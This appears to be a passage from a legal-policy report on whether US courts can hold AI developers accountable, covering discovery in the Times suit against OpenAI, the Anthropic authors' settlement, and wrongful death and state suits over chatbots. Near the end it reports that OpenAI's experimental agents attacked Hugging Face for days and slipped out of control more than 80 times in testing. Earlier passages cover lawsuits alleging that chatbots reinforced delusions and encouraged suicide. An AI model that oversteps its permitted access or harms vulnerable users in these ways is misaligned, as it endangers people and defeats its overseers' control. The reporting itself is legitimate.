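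The short overall medians mostly reflect cases that the parties settled or dropped, or that a judge dismissed. A plaintiff who has to take an AI developer to trial should expect a wait closer to the trial figures of about three years in Northern California and more than four in Southern New York. Only 1,462 cases nationwide, or about 0.4%, reached trial. Judges are also busy. In June 2026, Southern New York had 17,477 pending civil and criminal cases, or 624 for each judgeship, according to U.S. Courts.

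The table covers only the time from a case's filing to its close. It has no figures for preliminary injunctions, the time to the first binding order, or the time to compliance.

### Harms that never become lawsuits

All of these collections start with people who complained. In *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Gules-Guctas (2023) used interviews and court records to study how people reach that point. They often received no explanation and could not tell whether the computer had made a mistake, and agency hearings did not help them find out. Those who reached court were persistent and, unlike most people harmed by a private company, could bring a due process claim.

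A database that begins with the complaint would record nothing of the investigation before it, which can take even experienced litigators years. In 2021 Foxglove, the group behind the British visa and exam challenges, began investigating an algorithm that appeared to single out disabled people for benefit fraud checks. It planned to sue but first needed to know how the algorithm worked. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes what the group had learned after three years, chiefly that the system gives each claimant a risk score and passes cases to staff for review.

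No one has a full count of the systems that could have led to a lawsuit. Brown and colleagues chart examples of benefits software by state, and list more than a dozen programs just in the states from Alabama through Florida in alphabetical order. For the whole country, they describe "several major challenges" over ten years. Some of the unchallenged programs may work well, but some bad ones probably never reached court.

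Plaintiffs can win most of their lawsuits even when courts correct only a small share of the harm. Suppose 100 agencies each run a faulty program that wrongly takes money from 100 people, for a total of 10,000 victims. At 60 agencies, nobody realizes that the software is to blame. At another 30, people suspect it but cannot find a lawyer, or the lawyer sees no way to prove the case. Plaintiffs sue the remaining 10 agencies and win nine times, a success rate of 90%. Four of the wins are class actions that repay all 100 victims, and five are individual suits that repay one person each. The courts have corrected 405 of the 10,000 harms, or about 4%.

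The lawyers in this example did nothing wrong. A legal aid office with money for one case should pick the one with the best documents and the most sympathetic client, because a loss could set a bad precedent. That choice raises the win rate but doesn't make courts any better at finding the other 90 programs.

Missing information can also make courts look less effective than they are. If four of the agencies that nobody sued read about the class actions, fixed their programs and repaid everyone, the number of people helped would roughly double, but no litigation database would show it. Confidential settlements hide both successes and failures. *AI meets the gavel*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that the parties in one of the leading wrongful death cases against a generative AI company have agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The company may have promised to change its product, or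 it may only have paid the family. A researcher applying Stewart's $50,000 threshold could not tell whether to count the case as a success.

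## What courts manage to learn about AI systems

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, and has spent most of the time since trying to find out what OpenAI did with Times articles. The Daily News, The Intercept and other publishers have joined the litigation. They have inspected OpenAI's training data, obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations and questioned OpenAI staff under oath. The case is about copying rather than safety, but it shows in detail what a court can obtain from a frontier AI developer and how long that takes.

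The publishers wanted to know how many of their articles OpenAI had used to train its models, and how often ChatGPT repeated those articles to users. The answers are relevant to OpenAI's main defense, fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

### Inspecting the training data

In February 2024, the Times asked OpenAI for documents about Times articles in the training data. OpenAI agreed to let the plaintiffs inspect the data, but the two sides argued for months about how. That September, OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient way to search the data itself. It proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' experts could run searches on laptops that OpenAI provided. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes for trial judge Sidney Stein, ordered OpenAI to set it up.

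A sandbox protects trade secrets because the data never leave the company's control, but it also makes the plaintiffs depend on the company they are suing. In a later motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) describe nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week and say that OpenAI's engineers erased all the plaintiffs' programs and search results on one machine. OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had requested a change to the machine, that the change wiped only the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times could have run its searches again. A year after their first request, the publishers were still negotiating over searches for OpenAI to run on their behalf.

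### Saving chats that users had deleted

The publishers needed OpenAI's logs of past conversations to learn what ChatGPT had told its users, and they requested the logs in May 2024. Meanwhile, OpenAI was deleting some of those conversations, including chats that users had asked it to delete. In January 2025 Wang refused to make OpenAI save everything, but asked whether it could set the deleted chats aside or remove the users' identities. By May OpenAI still had not said it would do so without a court order. On May 13, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to keep all log data it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

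OpenAI took its objection to Stein, who upheld the order on June 26 after an hours-long tutorial on generative AI, according to Law360. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible for a few users, but most people who delete a chat probably do so because it is personal.

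OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The duty had begun more than 16 months into the lawsuit and lasted about four and a half months. The publishers say that since the Times sued, OpenAI has destroyed billions of chats and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. OpenAI says it compresses chats because it has too many to store any other way.

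### Twenty million conversations

The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats in May 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked the court for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's number. They wanted a large sample because relevant chats are rare. Their expert estimated that between 1 and 6 in every 100,000 chats related to their articles, so a sample of 20,000 might easily contain none, while 20 million should contain between 200 and 1,200. In a lawsuit over a rare but dangerous behavior, the plaintiff's experts would likewise have to search more strangers' conversations if the behavior were rarer.

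OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample and said it had never agreed to. It was already removing names and contact details, but a chat without a name can still describe someone's finances or immigration status. In a brief to Stein, OpenAI (2025) noted that AOL had released the search queries of 650,000 users in 2006 with the names removed, and that Times reporters had identified one of the users. OpenAI proposed to search the sample for chats with passages that matched the publishers' articles, produce only those chats, and describe the rest with automated labels.

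Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. She reasoned that even chats unrelated to the news were relevant, because OpenAI's defense relied on the many other things people do with ChatGPT. Stein agreed in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that the protective order, the sample's reduced size, and the removal of identifying details protected users' privacy.

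OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people. But the publishers would have seen only the chats that the agreed searches found, and those searches might have missed a close paraphrase of an article. The judges could reasonably have chosen either course. It is more troubling that the people whose chats were at stake had no say in the decision. OpenAI argued on their behalf, but it also had its own reasons for wanting to disclose less.

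OpenAI delivered the first version in December 2025. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per chat by Wang's calculation, and she called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on January 22, 2026, 20 months after the publishers first asked for chat logs and shortly before the deadline for gathering evidence.

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text in the sample, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI can fairly call this rate of about one in 830,000 chats rare, but it has tens of billions of logs, and 10 billion chats would contain about 12,000 copies at the same rate. The true rate may also be higher. The publishers say OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the chats they had selected, over a million of them because it had since deleted the originals.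 If Stein was right that infringing users are more likely to delete their chats, the sample would contain too few of those users' chats.

### The chats that OpenAI had already prepared

The publishers now say much of this fight was unnecessary. In January 2026 they questioned Vincent Monaco, whom OpenAI chose to testify for the company about its own investigations of copied text. Wang found that he was poorly prepared and that the objections during his testimony had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, so she ordered him to testify again.

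At the second session, in April, Monaco described an internal project called Giraffe, which developed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted text. According to the publishers, the project had collected 78 million chats by June 2023, removed the identifying details and built tools to search them. Monaco had earlier told the court in a sworn statement that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content, and that building one would be expensive. When the publishers asked about the chats again in May, OpenAI answered that these had been on the inspection machine for over a year, but the publishers had not recognized them.

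Some of OpenAI's statements may have been literally true. Searching 78 million prepared chats is much easier than searching tens of billions in compressed storage, and OpenAI says that Giraffe addressed a different question from the publishers'. But a judge deciding how large a sample was practical would have wanted to know about the smaller collection, and Wang had no way to discover it herself. She learned of it because the publishers could afford to keep asking. By their count, they needed at least 14 motions and 11 hearings before filing for sanctions in July 2026.

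The news outlets asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, and to treat it as established that ChatGPT had reproduced their work on a substantial scale. In August OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI was still citing the sample in its briefs in October.

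OpenAI, in turn, has sought the prompts behind the examples of copying in the Times's complaint, and testimony from the consultant who worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of how its staff used OpenAI's models. An individual who sues over a chatbot should expect similar demands, probably including one for her own conversations with it.

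The court's log of filings grew from 1,266 entries in early 2026 to 1,617 when the publishers filed for sanctions and 2,207 by October 23. By then, both sides had asked Stein to decide major issues without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the publishers, who claim rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for his ruling in November. After almost three years, the court has a great deal of evidence but has not yet decided whether the training was legal.

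Some of the delay came from the parties' choices rather than from the technology. When music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, Anthropic volunteered a complete sample of five million prompts and answers, according to OpenAI's brief. This was quicker but gave users less protection.

### A rejected job applicant against Workday

Derek Mobley had far fewer resources than the Times when he sued Workday in February 2023. Employers use Workday's software to screen job applicants. As Barcott summarizes the complaint, Mobley is an African American man over 40 who says the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

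Mobley could not see how the software had scored him, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. She let most of a revised version go ahead that July, 17 months after he had sued. A rejection he received at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, helped his case by suggesting that no human had read his application. Clues like this are valuable because an outsider can collect them without access to the system.

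In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to be notified and join the age discrimination claim. That July, two and a half years into the case, she ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on features from HiredScore, a company it had acquired. The plaintiffs needed that order to learn which employers had used this part of the software. Evidence about a hiring tool is also scattered, because the vendor knows how the program works while each employer knows how it set the program up and whom it hired.

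### What discovery could reach at a frontier developer

US courts can order a company to produce almost anything that is relevant to a claim or defense, as long as the burden is proportionate and the material isn't privileged. In a negligence suit over a dangerous model, that could include:

- the results of safety tests, and any warnings from the people who ran them;
- logs of incidents in which the model behaved dangerously;
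- internal messages about whether to release it;
- supervised access to the model for the plaintiff's experts.

The copyright case has a rough equivalent for each of these. The publishers have questioned OpenAI about its internal evaluations of copying and obtained its chat logs, and their experts have worked in the sandbox. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million chats that predate its filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

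But discovery is limited to evidence relevant to the legal theory of the case. The publishers can demand OpenAI's research on copied articles, but they have no right to its tests of whether its models help people make biological weapons, however alarming the results. A court could spend years examining a frontier developer and learn almost nothing about its most dangerous model if nobody sued over that model.

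**Surviving a motion to dismiss.** A motion to dismiss normally comes before discovery, and it is a serious obstacle for anyone worried about a model that has not yet hurt people. In 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a 200-page complaint accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of misusing personal data for training. He accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but told the plaintiffs they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting", as Barcott reports. He allowed them to file an amended complaint. Mobley could point to a rejection in the middle of the night, but an outsider who suspects that a company ignored a bad safety test usually has no such specific fact to cite unless an employee leaks one.

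**Trade secrets** have slowed discovery more than they have prevented it, because a judge can limit who sees a secret. OpenAI also controls its own data, so courts can reach that data more easily than material held by an outside publisher, like the one that withheld Idaho's assessment manual. The sandbox could be adapted to let experts test an unreleased model. The experts would need to use the developer's computers, perhaps to run millions of test prompts, and each interruption could start a new dispute between the two sides.

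**Privilege.** The privilege for legal advice, which may have kept key documents out of the Robodebt class action, has exceptions. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to disclose its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting data that came from LibGen, a pirate library. She thought the messages could show whether any infringement was willful, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). But she declined, for the time being, to make OpenAI produce or even list any evaluations of copying it had run since the lawsuits began.

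That refusal could matter a lot in a safety case. A developer that expects to be sued could have its lawyers commission the most sensitive tests and then claim the results are privileged. The claim should fail for tests the company would have run anyway, and privilege does not cover the underlying facts. But a plaintiff who doesn't know about a test is unlikely to ask the questions that would reveal those facts.

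**Missing records.** A company generally doesn't have to preserve evidence until it expects a lawsuit. The publishers say OpenAI keeps its logs in searchable form for 30 days, then deletes or compresses them. A person who discovers a harm months later may find that the logs are hard to search or gone, and that the company has replaced the model that caused the harm. Stewart proposes a duty to keep the version that was running, which would help, especially if it also covered incident records.

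### Who else sees the evidence

The public cannot see most of what the publishers have learned. The public copy of their sanctions motion blacks out much of Monaco's testimony, including most of what he said about Giraffe. Both sides' main briefs of October 2026 are public only in redacted form, with the full versions under seal. PayAuthors notes this for OpenAI's brief, and its *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) does so for the publishers' brief.

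Some evidence does become public. In September 2026, newly unsealed records showed that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that publishers faced an "existential threat" from "largely substitutive" AI products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). This helps the publishers because a court weighing fair use considers whether the new product replaces the original.

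The public has a stronger right to see documents that lawyers use to argue a motion than documents the two sides have only exchanged. How much the public learns therefore depends on how far a case gets. If OpenAI had settled with the publishers in 2025, messages like Turley's might have stayed in the lawyers' files.

Regulators have no automatic access either. A protective order usually limits the evidence to the lawsuit, so a lawyer who found a frightening safety test could not send it to a government agency. The agency could use its own powers to demand the test from the company, but only if it knew the test existed. It could also ask the judge to change the order. A better solution would be for judges to write an exception into protective orders in AI cases, letting lawyers report evidence of serious danger to a named regulator in confidence. Florida has gone further since 1990 by barring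 its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard.

### Whether judges can assess technical evidence

US federal judges, and judges in many states, must decide whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony. The Supreme Court listed considerations for this decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), including whether anyone can test the theory, how often the method produces errors, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it.

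Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges about this list in *Asking the Gatekeepers*. About nine in ten approved of judges screening scientific evidence. But when asked to explain the ideas, only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether some result could prove a theory wrong), and only 4% of error rates. They did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which require less knowledge of statistics.

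The result about error rates is discouraging because much of the evidence in AI cases consists of error rates. For example, a judge needs to understand that a fraud detector that is wrong about 1% of innocent people will accuse 10,000 of every million innocent people it checks. Still, the survey measured what judges could explain when an interviewer called, not what they could learn from opposing lawyers over several months.

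In an experiment closer to the actual task, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges a written description of a fictional sexual harassment suit in which the plaintiff wanted to present a psychologist's study. Some judges read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and they were no more likely to admit the sound study than the flawed ones.

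The judges had no opposing expert to point out the missing control group, so the experiment probably overstates how often a flaw would go unnoticed in a case like the Times's, where both sides can easily afford experts. It may be more realistic for a case like Mobley's. The low rate of admission is also a problem for plaintiffs, who usually need an expert to show that an AI system caused their injury, and a judge who cannot tell good research from bad may exclude both.

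Both studies are about 25 years old, and neither involved software. The OpenAI case suggests that a judge can handle many technical disputes with ordinary skepticism. Wang needed only division to see that something was wrong with 19 billion redactions. But when OpenAI told her in September 2024 that searching its training data would take a very long time, she would not have known whether that was true even if she had understood machine learning perfectly.

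A judge can learn what training is, or why a model sometimes repeats a passage, from a tutorial like the one Stein attended. This should prevent basic mistakes, but it does not solve that problem, because a tutorial cannot show what is on a company's servers.

Federal judges can also appoint their own experts and make the parties pay for them, but they rarely do. In a 1993 survey of federal judges by Cecil and Willging for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only about a fifth of respondents had ever appointed one. American judges are used to letting each side present its own evidence, and they may worry that a jury would defer to the court's expert.

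Courts have good reason to use neutral experts more often in AI lawsuits. In September 2026 OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed that they funded a key study they cited. By OpenAI's account, the court granted its motion and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. But neutral experts on frontier models could be hard to find, because many of the people who know most about these models work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to.

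A special master with technical training would probably have helped more in the Times's case. One with authority to inspect OpenAI's systems in 2024 could have asked its engineers what they had already searched, and might have found the Giraffe chats two years earlier. The parties would have had to pay the special master, but hardly more than they spent on 11 hearings. The main risk is another round of appeals, because a party can ask the judge to overrule a special master. OpenAI's challenges to Wang's order for the 20 million chats took about two months and did not change it.

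## Lawsuits against AI developers after people were harmed

The New York Times has waited almost three years for a ruling on whether OpenAI could legally train on its articles. Three authors sued Anthropic eight months after the Times sued OpenAI. They got a ruling on training in ten months, and their case ended in the largest copyright recovery in US history. Families have sued over deaths they blame on chatbots, and states have sued over what they call false promises of safety. Judges have decided much less in those cases, but the companies have already changed their products.

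### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reports that the thriller novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic had bought some of the books it used and downloaded millions of others from pirate libraries such as LibGen.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but he treated downloading the books as a separate act of copying. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), he held that companies may train on books they have legally bought, but he did not excuse the pirated copies. Anthropic could therefore have legally trained the same model on the same books if it had bought them.

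That narrow ruling still exposed Anthropic to very large damages. Copyright law sets damages for each work, so the authors did not have to prove how much money each had lost. The usual minimum is $750 per work, and the maximum, for willful infringement, is $150,000. For the 482,460 books on the final list, that is about $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic asked an appeals court to undo Alsup's decision to let the case proceed as a class action, but agreed to settle in August 2025, before the court responded.

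The settlement pays about $3,000 per book, before costs and legal fees. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, approved it on July 20, 2026, 23 months after the authors sued. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), owners had claimed 91.3% of the books by April. Only about a third of eligible Robodebt victims had registered by then, but publishers and authors' groups had supplied the book owners' contact details. Several people have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

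The case probably changed little about how Anthropic trains its models. The company had started buying and scanning print books in 2024, before the authors sued. Authors keep their claims over Claude's output and over any conduct after August 2025, so the settlement does not license future training. Alsup's ruling on training stands, but Silicon Canals points out that it does not bind other courts. According to Wilf-Townsend, no other copyright decision had cost an AI developer a large sum by May 2026.

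The deterrent against piracy is much stronger. Anthropic is paying about $3,000 for each book it could have bought used for a few dollars. But courts could set that amount because Congress had fixed damages per work and the pirate libraries' catalogs showed what Anthropic had taken. No statute fixes damages for releasing a dangerous model, and people injured by a chatbot have to prove how it hurt them.

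### The first ruling on a chatbot and a death

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company runs Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, and Setzer had become attached to one of them. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had invested in the company.

Her suit relied partly on product liability, which can make a company pay for injuries from a defective product even if the company was careful. A plaintiff can argue that the design was defective, for instance because the app kept a suicidal teenager talking when it could have ended the conversation. She can also argue that the company failed to warn users about a danger it knew or should have known about. Negligence requires proof that the company was careless, but it covers services as well as products.

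On May 21, 2025, seven months after Garcia sued, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue, including wrongful death and unfair trade practices. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The founders remained defendants because of their personal involvement in the app. Google remained a defendant because Garcia had sufficiently alleged that it gave significant help and knew of the dangers, according to Tech Justice Law, the legal group that represented her.

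The companies' main defense was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words because users have a right to receive them. Conway replied that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", according to Futurism. She could still have accepted a better argument later in the case.

A better argument against applying product liability to chatbots comes from a 1991 case about an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book, although readers who trusted it had eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The judges worried that such liability would discourage people from publishing ideas. Conway addressed this concern by treating Character.AI as a product only so far as Garcia complained about the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction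 works well for a missing age check but less well for a chatbot that agrees with everything, because the company's design choices affect users mainly through the words the chatbot produces.

Section 230, which defeated many suits against social media platforms, is a weaker defense for chatbot companies because their own software writes the answers. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that the statute does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of what ChatGPT writes. Whether it applies would be harder to decide if a chatbot merely repeated a post from a website, or if a user had designed the character who gave the harmful advice.

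No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Garcia and the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms. The two best-known early cases against AI developers have both ended in settlements that leave the main legal questions to other judges.

### What families have to prove against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents say it isolated him from his family and coached him toward suicide.

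OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The referrals help OpenAI's defense, but they also suggest that its software repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway. The Raines at least have the conversations, while Mobley, the rejected job applicant, had to infer what Workday's software had done from the time of an email.

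Seven more suits followed in November 2025. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one by the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide. The family blames changes that came with the GPT-4o model. In February 2026 a California court put 12 cases before one judge, so the parties don't have to repeat the same arguments and discovery in each case. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the cases share the allegation that a chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

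By December there were 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families reply that OpenAI chose to favor emotional intimacy over safety, and that this was a design defect.

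Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service affects who has to explain the system. Under one California test for defective product designs, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Missing safety tests would weaken OpenAI's defense in such a case, much as missing bias tests weakened the South Wales police's. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would have to prove carelessness themselves, though they would not necessarily lose. Another California judge decided that social media platforms were not products but let a negligence claim against them continue.

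Cases in which a user harmed someone else are harder. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. That defense is strong if his questions looked ordinary, but much weaker if OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations, which discovery could reveal.

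Some plaintiffs invoke rules that already apply to human professionals. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died earlier in 2026 say that ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Under this theory, a judge would not have to decide whether software is a product, but licensing laws were written for people who can hold a license.

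Two other rulings came on April 13, 2026. The first concerned Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. His estate had sued in federal court and his mother's estate in state court, and OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because the two overlapped. Seeborg refused because he had substantial doubt that the state case would settle everything, Courthouse News reported. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was to blame.

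The second ruling was an emergency order. A woman said that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her, that it had reinforced his delusions, and that he would use it again to threaten her. Within days of her complaint, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only prevented the company from restoring it before the hearing.

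### States that sue over promises of safety

In a consumer protection case, a state's lawyers can compare what OpenAI said about safety with what the company knew, without having to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states accuse OpenAI of using safety measures as a façade, including an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and an age rating of 12 or 13 and over for its app. They also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*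 (2026).

OpenAI answered that it has age-specific protections that many rivals lack, and that states should regulate the whole industry rather than one company. It has a point about fairness, since an order against OpenAI alone would leave teenagers free to move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. But if a state waited until it could sue every company at once, it might never sue any of them.

The suits also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On August 3, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the attack. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they wanted the company to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it could run them safely. Six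 of the 15 states were among the eight that sued ten weeks later, and Iowa's complaint includes a separate claim about the testing of agents.

The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned (Stanciuc, 2026, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*). A false advertising claim is a poor basis for that order, because the natural remedy for a misleading promise is to make OpenAI stop making it, and OpenAI could then continue the research.

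The states' other theory, public nuisance, fits the demand better. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a shared right, such as public health or safety, and a judge can order those responsible to end it. But courts disagree about how far the theory goes. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of a lawful product. Even a sympathetic judge would have trouble writing the order, since no agreed test could prove that a self-improving model is aligned. The order might amount to a ban, or OpenAI and the states might spend years arguing over whether the company had complied.

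Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Its ten claims include two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The state also named Altman as a defendant and has since asked a judge to halt the development of new models. Because each state has its own courts, OpenAI could win in Kansas and lose in Montana on almost the same complaint.

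California, where OpenAI is based, sued the company in mid-November 2026. Its suit is more about the testing of agents than about conversations with teenagers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

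The figure matters because California obtained it before filing the suit. An attorney general can demand documents while still investigating, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first. That power has limits. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, and would not give details of all the incidents. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October its own review had found nothing close to the July attack. California says OpenAI and others have found similar attacks since. Discovery could show which account is more accurate.

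### What the companies changed, and why

OpenAI and Character Technologies have both made their chatbots more restrictive for teenagers while defending these suits, though no judge had ordered them to.

| Date | Lawsuit or ruling | Product change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies and others | |
| May 2025 | Most of Garcia's claims survive | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | |
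| September 2025 | | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI removes open-ended chat for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character Technologies; Garcia agrees to settle | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | |
| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | |

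The Raine lawsuit and the publicity around it best explain when OpenAI introduced parental controls. OpenAI promised the controls on the day the Raines sued and released them about five weeks later. It had probably done some of the work already, since few companies could design and test such a feature in five weeks. It is hard to separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of the press coverage, because reporters learned of Adam's conversations through the complaint. No judge had ruled in the case, so OpenAI was responding to the prospect of losing and to public anger.

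The controls help only if parents use them, and parents who see no danger have no reason to look for them. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, seven months after the controls were released. His father, who is now suing OpenAI, says the family had never worried about ChatGPT.

Legislation explains the timing of Character.AI's age limit better than Garcia's lawsuit does. Character Technologies kept offering teenagers open-ended chat for a year after Garcia sued and for six months after she won her ruling. In October 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company announced its new limit the day after the senators introduced their bill. Litigation probably still contributed by making teenage users expensive to keep and by giving legislators a well-documented example. Garcia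 had testified before Congress in September.

The Kentucky Attorney General also complains that the limit removed only one feature, and that minors could still use another, called Stories, to set up explicit and romantic scenes between characters.

OpenAI's earlier plans best explain **ChatGPT for Teens**. The company had said in September 2025 that it would estimate users' ages and send minors to a more restricted version. Florida's lawsuit may have sped up the work, and so may the negotiations that led to Meta's settlement with the states over teenagers' safety the same month. The eight states had not yet sued. Fortune notes that all of the incidents in their complaints may predate the new version, but the states doubt that it is any safer. In October, the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

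All three changes protect minors, although many plaintiffs are adults or the families of adults. Zane Shamblin was 23, so neither parental controls nor a teen version would have applied to him. If the companies were responding only to the risk of paying damages, they should have been about as worried about adults, so their focus on teenagers suggests that they were also watching legislators and the press. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, OpenAI does offer one safeguard to all users, a reminder to take a break after a long session.

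### Rulings and model releases

Judge Conway took seven months to decide whether Garcia could proceed, and Judge Alsup took ten to rule on training in the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic. Both rulings were quick for federal litigation, but between the authors' complaint and Alsup's ruling, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

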